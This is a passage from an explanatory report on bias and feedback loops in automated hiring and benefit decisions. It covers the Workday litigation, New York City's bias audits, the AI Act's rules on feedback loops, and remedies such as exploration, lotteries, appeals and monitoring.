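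Lin also let a claim proceed that the software violates the Americans with Disabilities Act by treating gaps in employment history as a sign of disability. Of the claims in these cases, this one is the most similar to the graduate scheme's penalty for career breaks. The law would not directly protect someone who took time off to care for a parent, but they would also benefit if a court made a vendor remove the penalty because it harms disabled people. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 also continue. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

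These rulings decide only whether the claims can go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Workday denies it and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

The case is also weak evidence about language models. Mobley sued less than three months after ChatGPT's release, so the rejections in his original complaint almost certainly did not come from a chatbot-style model. The Eightfold complaint alleges that a large language model contributes to the scores, but its legal claims are about secrecy, and showing that the model is biased would take a different kind of evidence.

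California's civil rights regulations hold employers responsible for discrimination by automated tools. They also allow a court to consider whether an employer tested its tools for bias, which gives employers a reason to test before anyone sues.

### What do mandatory audits detect?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have had it independently audited for bias within the past year, to publish a summary of the audit, and to give candidates ten business days' notice. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the most often selected group. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although this would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue under discrimination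 law.

The law covers a tool only if it replaces or outweighs human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Because employers have this discretion, a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer has broken the law.

The city rarely checked whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Mills reports that the department has investigated on its own initiative since January 2026 and has issued its first fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

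Even an honest audit can miss a serious bias if it pools the results for different jobs. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants for two jobs.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 480 of 800 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 60 of 200 (30%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.50 |
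| Both jobs together | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 0.93 |

The pooled ratio is well above 0.8, the usual US threshold, but Black applicants for the finance job are half as likely to be selected as white applicants.

The Stanford-led study of pymetrics's hiring records found this pattern in practice. The software passed the test overall but failed it for Black applicants in about 11% of positions. Bommasani and colleagues also found adverse impact on Asian applicants in 5.3% of the positions they could test. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most favoured group for the same positions, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people. Grouping positions into broad occupations still hid most of the problem. The company had tried to remove such gaps from each model before using it, so tests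 before launch evidently weren't enough.

Some positions will fail by chance when researchers test hundreds of them. The 11% for Black applicants allows for this, and without the correction it would be about 18%. The true extent could also be greater, because more than half of applicants did not state their race and the researchers had to leave out positions with too few who did. A failed test can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may still show that the tool selects people who do the job better, and the pymetrics records can't show whether it does.

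New York's rules allow a vendor to supply data from several employers for one audit, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the official worked example appears to merge all of it. An employer can therefore comply with an audit that would overlook the finance job. But an auditor who only tested each position separately could miss a small gap that runs through all of them, because modest bias is harder to detect in smaller samples.

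### Does the AI Act's rule on feedback loops cover fixed weights?

An annual audit compares groups but doesn't test whether last year's decisions caused this year's gap. Article 15(4) of the AI Act comes closer to addressing this problem. It applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any feedback loop that remains.

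Whether Article 15(4) covers a language model with fixed weights depends on what counts as learning. If the graduate scheme pastes its latest recruits' files into the prompt each year, the model's weights stay the same, so a vendor could argue that the model has learned nothing. The better reading is probably that the article does apply, because the duty concerns the whole system, and the system's behaviour changes with its own past decisions. The Act's definition of an AI system also allows for systems that adapt after deployment, and the hiring game with four invented groups showed that a prompt containing past results can be enough to produce a strong bias. But the wording also allows the opposite reading, and no court has ruled on the question.

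Article 15 also may not bind the party that creates the loop. It applies to the provider, usually the vendor that built the system. If the vendor sells a tool without a memory and the employer starts adding old files to the prompt, the employer has created the loop, but it would take on the provider's duties only if this amounted to a substantial modification of the system.

A company that retrains its model once a year could argue that each version is a new system that never learns while in use. Article 10 covers much of this gap by requiring providers to examine their training data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A vendor that uses its own past rejections as training labels would have to consider where those labels came from.

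Neither article deals well with missing evidence. An employer that wrongly stops hiring from group B gets no new data about that group, so there may be no biased input to find. Article 15(4) also doesn't cover applicants rewriting their CVs in a style that the model scores higher if the system itself never changes.

### Effects over time and across employers

Other parts of the AI Act require providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their use, which could reveal that a group's acceptance rate is falling year after year. Colorado's yearly assessments might have done the same. But monitoring shows later outcomes only for the people a system accepted, and none of the rules described here requires an employer to find out whether its rejections were right. Outdated assumptions are even harder to challenge, because discrimination law does not prohibit those that harm everyone equally.

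The law also tends to apply to one employer at a time. If ten companies use the same model and it leads them all to reject an applicant, the applicant may have no claim against any of them, since each can point to an ordinary rejection. Bommasani and colleagues give several reasons why US agencies would struggle to detect such systemic exclusion. Those excluded may not share a characteristic that discrimination law protects. Employers with at least 100 staff report their workforce's demographics to the EEOC, but only as anonymous totals, so officials can't follow an applicant from one company to the next. Measures of market concentration aren't a reliable guide either, because models from different vendors can reject the same people.

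Competition law forbids employers to agree on wages. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that employers who rely on one vendor, especially one that pools their data, may also compete less for workers. That is a reason for regulators to investigate, but sharing a vendor is not in itself an unlawful agreement.

Holding vendors liable is the most promising route in current law. The SCHUFA ruling and the Workday case both focus on the company that produced the score rather than the customer that used it. If a court ordered a vendor to disclose its records, it could see how the same software treated applicants at many employers, which a lawsuit against a single employer would not show. Sellers reports that, according to court filings, Workday's tools rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the period in question.

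Researchers can't count on vendors to share such records voluntarily. Pymetrics did, but Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider a right of access like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million EU users to give researchers access to some of their data.

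## What can stop a feedback loop from entrenching bias?

An employer can learn whether its system rejects good candidates by hiring some of the people it rejects and seeing how they do. Researchers call this exploration, choosing an option that currently looks worse to learn whether it is. It interrupts the loop in which a system collects results only for the people it accepted. Other loops need other remedies, and nearly all of them have drawbacks for someone.

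### Accepting people the system would reject

In the earlier example, an employer stopped hiring from group B, the people with career breaks, because only five of the group's first ten recruits succeeded. The group's true success rate is 70%. Suppose the employer accepts 20 rejected applicants from B at random and 14 succeed. The group's record rises from 5 in 10 to 19 in 30, or 63%, which passes the 60% threshold, so the employer starts hiring from the group again.

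In a trial of 20 people, there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 13 would succeed and B would stay excluded. With 40 people, that risk falls to about 12%.

The employer has to pick at random which rejected applicants to accept. If a recruiter picked the 20 most promising, the employer would learn little about the others. Random acceptance also gives each rejected applicant a known chance of getting in, so the employer can weight its records as the police could in the urn model. If it accepts one in 50 rejected applicants, it counts each one it accepts as 50 people.

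An employer can often learn faster by choosing the people it knows least about. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés, and only one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers built an ordinary predictor, which ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed, and a second model that added a bonus for uncertainty:

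score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the training data. The multiplier of 1.96 puts the score near the top of the range the data support, so the employer judges each applicant on an optimistic estimate.

For a single group such as B, a simple measure of uncertainty is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate so far and n is the number of hires. After five successes in ten, B's score is 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.158, or 0.81, which is well above 0.6, so the employer would have kept hiring from B. The bonus for uncertainty shrinks as hires accumulate, so if the rate were still 50% after 1,000 hires, the score would be 0.53 and the employer would stop.

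| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Interviews leading to a hire |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary predictor | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Predictor with uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |

The exploring model produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary predictor, but both did far better than the recruiters. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. They also added a quota to the ordinary predictor, which forced it to pick a fixed number of people from each batch of applicants, even if the batch had no strong candidates. This cut its hiring rate to about 10%.

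The company never used either model to select applicants. The researchers inferred results for applicants who had not been interviewed from those of similar people who had. "Success" meant being hired, so any prejudice among the company's interviewers would carry over into the measure. Performance ratings existed for only 296 people in the training data.

The real data also covered too short a period to show either model learning. The evidence that exploration weakens a feedback loop comes from simulations in which Black applicants became steadily more likely to succeed, and the exploring model learned this sooner. When a minority group's prospects got worse instead, the model sharply reduced the number it selected from that group, so the exploration bonus doesn't work as a permanent preference.

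A language model's mark of 66 contains no such uncertainty term, so an employer would need a separate statistical model of past results. Asking the language model to explore is less reliable. A bonus in the prompt worked in the hiring game with invented groups, but *Semantic Bandits* found that meaningful names for the options made models explore less, and severely harmed their results when the names' associations were wrong. "Career break" is a name of this kind, so it's safer to put the random draw in the ordinary software that turns marks into decisions.

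### Who bears the risk of a trial?

Accepting people regardless of their score can be expensive, so *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2021) limits the trials to a band below the cut-off. In the graduate scheme, the software might accept a small random share of people with marks between 60 and 70, which would give the applicant with 66 a chance.

Yang and colleagues proved that a firm that never explores keeps a biased estimate however long it runs, while exploring within a band can correct the bias under certain assumptions, including that the marks cluster around a single peak. But a large enough bias pushes people below the band. Our applicant would have scored 71 without a penalty, so a 15-point penalty would put her at 56, too low to be included. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues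 (2019) argue that a decision policy should not entirely neglect any part of the population, which would mean trying a few applicants below the band as well.

In hiring, the employer bears most of the loss when a trial fails, and it also learns the most from the trial. The recruit gets an opportunity she would otherwise have missed, though she may have given up another job for it. If the number of places is fixed, someone with a higher score loses one. These losses are real, but people can usually recover from them.

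A failed loan leaves the borrower in debt. In medicine the patient bears the risk, so clinical trials need consent and ethical review. Releasing a random sample of defendants whom a court considers dangerous would put possible victims at risk without their consent.

Fraud detection poses a different problem, because the agency learns outcomes only for the people it investigates. Exploring therefore means investigating some claimants at random, which burdens innocent people. Random checks may still be worthwhile if they are light. The Dutch tax office could have used a random sample to find out whether parents with dual nationality made more mistakes than other parents.

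Where experiments are unacceptable, differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. One releases 600, of whom 60 reoffend, and the other releases 800, of whom 120 reoffend. If the lenient judge released everyone the strict one would have, plus 200 more, then 60 of those extra 200 reoffended. That 30% rate could not be calculated from the strict judge's records alone.

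*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops a method for training models on data where several people made the decisions, and those decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. The data are useful because some people are more lenient than others. Automation tends to remove this variation, because a single system applies the same cut-off to every case. The operator could recreate it by moving the cut-off slightly at random from case to case.

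*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using experts' decisions in place of missing outcomes where the experts consistently agree. This requires no trial, but if the experts share a prejudice, the method would record their prejudiced decisions as correct.

None of this helps much when decisions change people's behaviour. The bank that charged more to customers with short credit histories would have to offer a random sample of them the standard rate. It would then see 70% of the sample miss a payment instead of 75%, and learn that its charges caused part of the gap. Better data wouldn't help Coate and Loury's workers, who need a reason to train, such as a subsidy.

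### Lotteries among near-equal candidates

A strict cut-off can give a place to someone with a mark of 71 and reject someone with 69, even though the higher mark is barely better evidence. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that organisations should draw lots in such cases. They start from the philosopher John Broome's view that people can have claims to a scarce good, and that someone with a slightly weaker claim still deserves some chance of getting it.

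Jain and colleagues randomise only near the cut-off, because a lottery among all candidates could give a kidney to a patient with a 1% chance of survival over one with a 99% chance. With 100 places, the top 50 candidates might get theirs automatically, and the next 100 would enter a weighted draw for the other 50.

One study tested a partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records, simulating a programme with room for a quarter of the people and meant for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing strictly by predicted risk found such people about 63% of the time, and the partial lottery lowered this by less than one percentage point. In simulations with several decision-makers, giving up about 2% of the expected benefit reduced systemic exclusion by more than 20%.

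For some kinds of model, holding the lottery only among people the models disagreed about had an even smaller downside. The researchers retrained a model 11 times on different samples of the data, accepted everyone selected by every version, and drew lots among those selected by only some. An employer could try something similar with several language models or prompts, though the Swiss result doesn't show how well that would work.

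Language models already give somewhat random marks, but these are no substitute for a deliberate lottery with known odds. Jain and colleagues reject the argument that inconsistent human judges already amount to a lottery, because bias can still concentrate the bad luck on particular groups.

A lottery weighted by biased marks is still biased, but a five-point penalty reduces an applicant's chances instead of eliminating them, and the employer sees how some people just below the cutoff perform. Employers must also run separate draws. An applicant with a one-in-five chance at each of ten employers has an 89% chance of at least one success if the draws are independent, but only a 20% chance if all ten use the same draw.

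Jain and colleagues would not randomise decisions in criminal justice, because each defendant is entitled to a judgment on the facts. The same reasoning applies to an accusation of benefit fraud.

### Do different models differ enough?

Employers could also reduce systemic exclusion by using different models. In a simulation of 20 firms by Kim and colleagues, about 20% of applicants got no interview when the firms picked models at random. If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have got no interview, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants.

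Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with cheaper models specialised for decisions at grading work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, and the pattern was much the same for a second vendor's product.

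Before buying a second model, an employer should run both models on the same old applications and compare the number of people both reject with the number expected by chance. Adding a different kind of evidence, such as a work sample, may help more than adding a different model, because it could reveal skills that every résumé reader misses.

Insisting on variety could also mean accepting a worse model, because the newest models tend to be accurate but similar to one another. Hedden and Raghavan argue that variety may change only who is excluded, not how many people are. If so, its main benefit is that an employer who disagrees with the others can produce evidence that they are wrong.

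### What appeals can and can't reveal

Appeals supply missing outcomes without a deliberate trial. When a claimant proves with payslips that a refusal was wrong, the agency learns the right answer in a case it would otherwise have counted as a sound refusal.

But people who appeal are rarely typical. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly refused people appeal and 2% of the others do, the agency receives 44 appeals and upholds 30. A critic could cite the 68% of appeals that succeed, and the agency could cite the 3% of refusals it has had to correct, but the true error rate is 30%.

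Training on appeals can create a new bias. If two groups each suffer 100 wrongful refusals, but 20 people appeal in one group and 5 in the other, the next model gets four times as many corrections for the group that appeals more. It may then become more generous to that group alone.

The agency can avoid both problems by re-examining a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. A sample of 200 would let it estimate the error rate to within about six percentage points. Michigan's agency eventually reversed 85% of the unappealed findings that the computer had made alone. Checking a few dozen of them in the first months would have exposed the problem.

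Someone also has to act on the results. Robodebt continued despite repeated defeats in tribunals, so each successful appeal should go to a person who can change the rule.

### Monitoring, expiry dates and a way back

A feedback loop can make a group's acceptance rate fall each year, but so can changes in the applicants or the job market. An organisation can separate these causes by keeping a frozen copy of the original system. In the graduate scheme, the copy would mark each year's applications without seeing any recent recruits' files. If the live system's penalty for career breaks grew and the copy's didn't, the company's own past decisions would be the likely cause. The copy sends no emails and needs only some computing power.

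This requires records of the model version, prompt and mark behind each decision, and of whether a person or a machine made it. It also can't show whether the original penalty was justified, because that still requires results from some rejected people. Detecting exclusion across employers would require somebody to link their records. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most research on hiring algorithms has looked at employers' interests and not at what happens to applicants.

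Permission to automate decisions can have an expiry date, so that it lapses on a fixed day unless a named person renews it on new evidence. If Michigan had given MiDAS permission for six months when it started in October 2013, that permission would have lapsed in April 2014 unless renewed, 16 months before the agency switched off the automatic findings.

Officials could still have renewed it without much thought, since they were praising the system's efficiency at the time. Renewal therefore needs to depend on specific evidence, such as the re-examined sample of refusals and a check of the prompt against current professional rules.

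Expiry dates work well for permissions, prompts and the notes a model writes to itself. They are riskier for data, since dropping old records sped up the drift in the police simulation. An organisation should keep its old records, particularly those of decisions that people made without a model, and label where each came from.

Managers are unlikely to let a system lapse if the work would then stop. After its layoffs, Michigan had fewer investigators to fall back on. An organisation can test its fallback by having staff decide a random 5% of cases without seeing the model's output. Out of 10,000 applications, that is 500 cases, or 25 hours' work at three minutes each. This keeps staff in practice and produces decisions that the model hasn't influenced. The fallback plan should also cover past cases, because switching off MiDAS's automatic findings did not cancel the debts they had already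 created.

### Training models to follow moral change

Expiry dates can prompt someone to replace an outdated rule, but that person still has to know what to replace it with. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, proposed training models to learn how moral views change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and trained 18 language models on it, two for each century, to stand in for people of the time.

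ProgressGym sets three tests for alignment methods. A method must keep up with values as they change, predict later values from earlier ones, and influence simulated people without holding back their moral development. The third test deals directly with a feedback loop, because the AI learns from the simulated people and they learn from its answers.

Some methods retrained the model on each century's values. Others extended the trend, so if support for a practice had fallen from 80% to 60%, the next target would be 40%. Neither approach was consistently better, and the researchers call the results "merely exploratory". Nearly all the text was in English, and the historical models reproduced historical trends only to a limited extent.

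A deeper problem is that someone must define progress. The prediction test scores a model higher when its values are closer to those of later centuries. The researchers describe their approach as value-neutral, but this scoring treats the direction history took as the right one. A medical model trained the same way could have counted the kidney formula's 1999 race adjustment as progress because it was newer. The researchers acknowledge that optimising too hard for a single flawed measure is dangerous and suggest combining several, though someone would have to choose those too.

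Other researchers doubt that there is a neutral answer. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress only relative to a fixed moral objective. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) objects that any fixed choice treats one moment's morality as universal. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), regular retraining doesn't solve this, because it changes the values a model aims at but doesn't let the model question the concepts behind them. But a system that could revise its own moral concepts might revise them badly while deciding people's claims.

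A narrower approach seems preferable for most automated decisions. A hospital can put the current guideline in the prompt, along with its date and the body that issued it, and withdraw it when a new edition appears. No such body issues social norms, so an organisation that puts a rule based on one in a prompt should at least record who chose the rule and when.

### What has anyone tried in practice?

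Most of these remedies have no published test against a feedback loop in a deployed language model system. Li and colleagues searched industry surveys and found no reports of firms using exploration methods in hiring, even with older kinds of software. Schools and medical schools have used lotteries for admissions, and hospitals have used them to allocate scarce COVID-19 treatments, but language models did not rank the candidates in those cases. ProgressGym is a research tool, not a deployed system.

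Appeals are probably the most common remedy, since UK law requires them for significant automated decisions. There is little public evidence on how often organisations use the outcomes of appeals to correct a language model. Developers regularly replace their models, which can remove an old bias, but the employer or agency that relies on a model doesn't decide when this happens.

The recruitment experiment in the Philippines comes closest to a trial of randomisation. Whether the AI interviewed an applicant was largely random, so at least one company has accepted random assignment on a large scale. But the company did not randomly hire people whom its recruiters would have rejected, which would have cost more.
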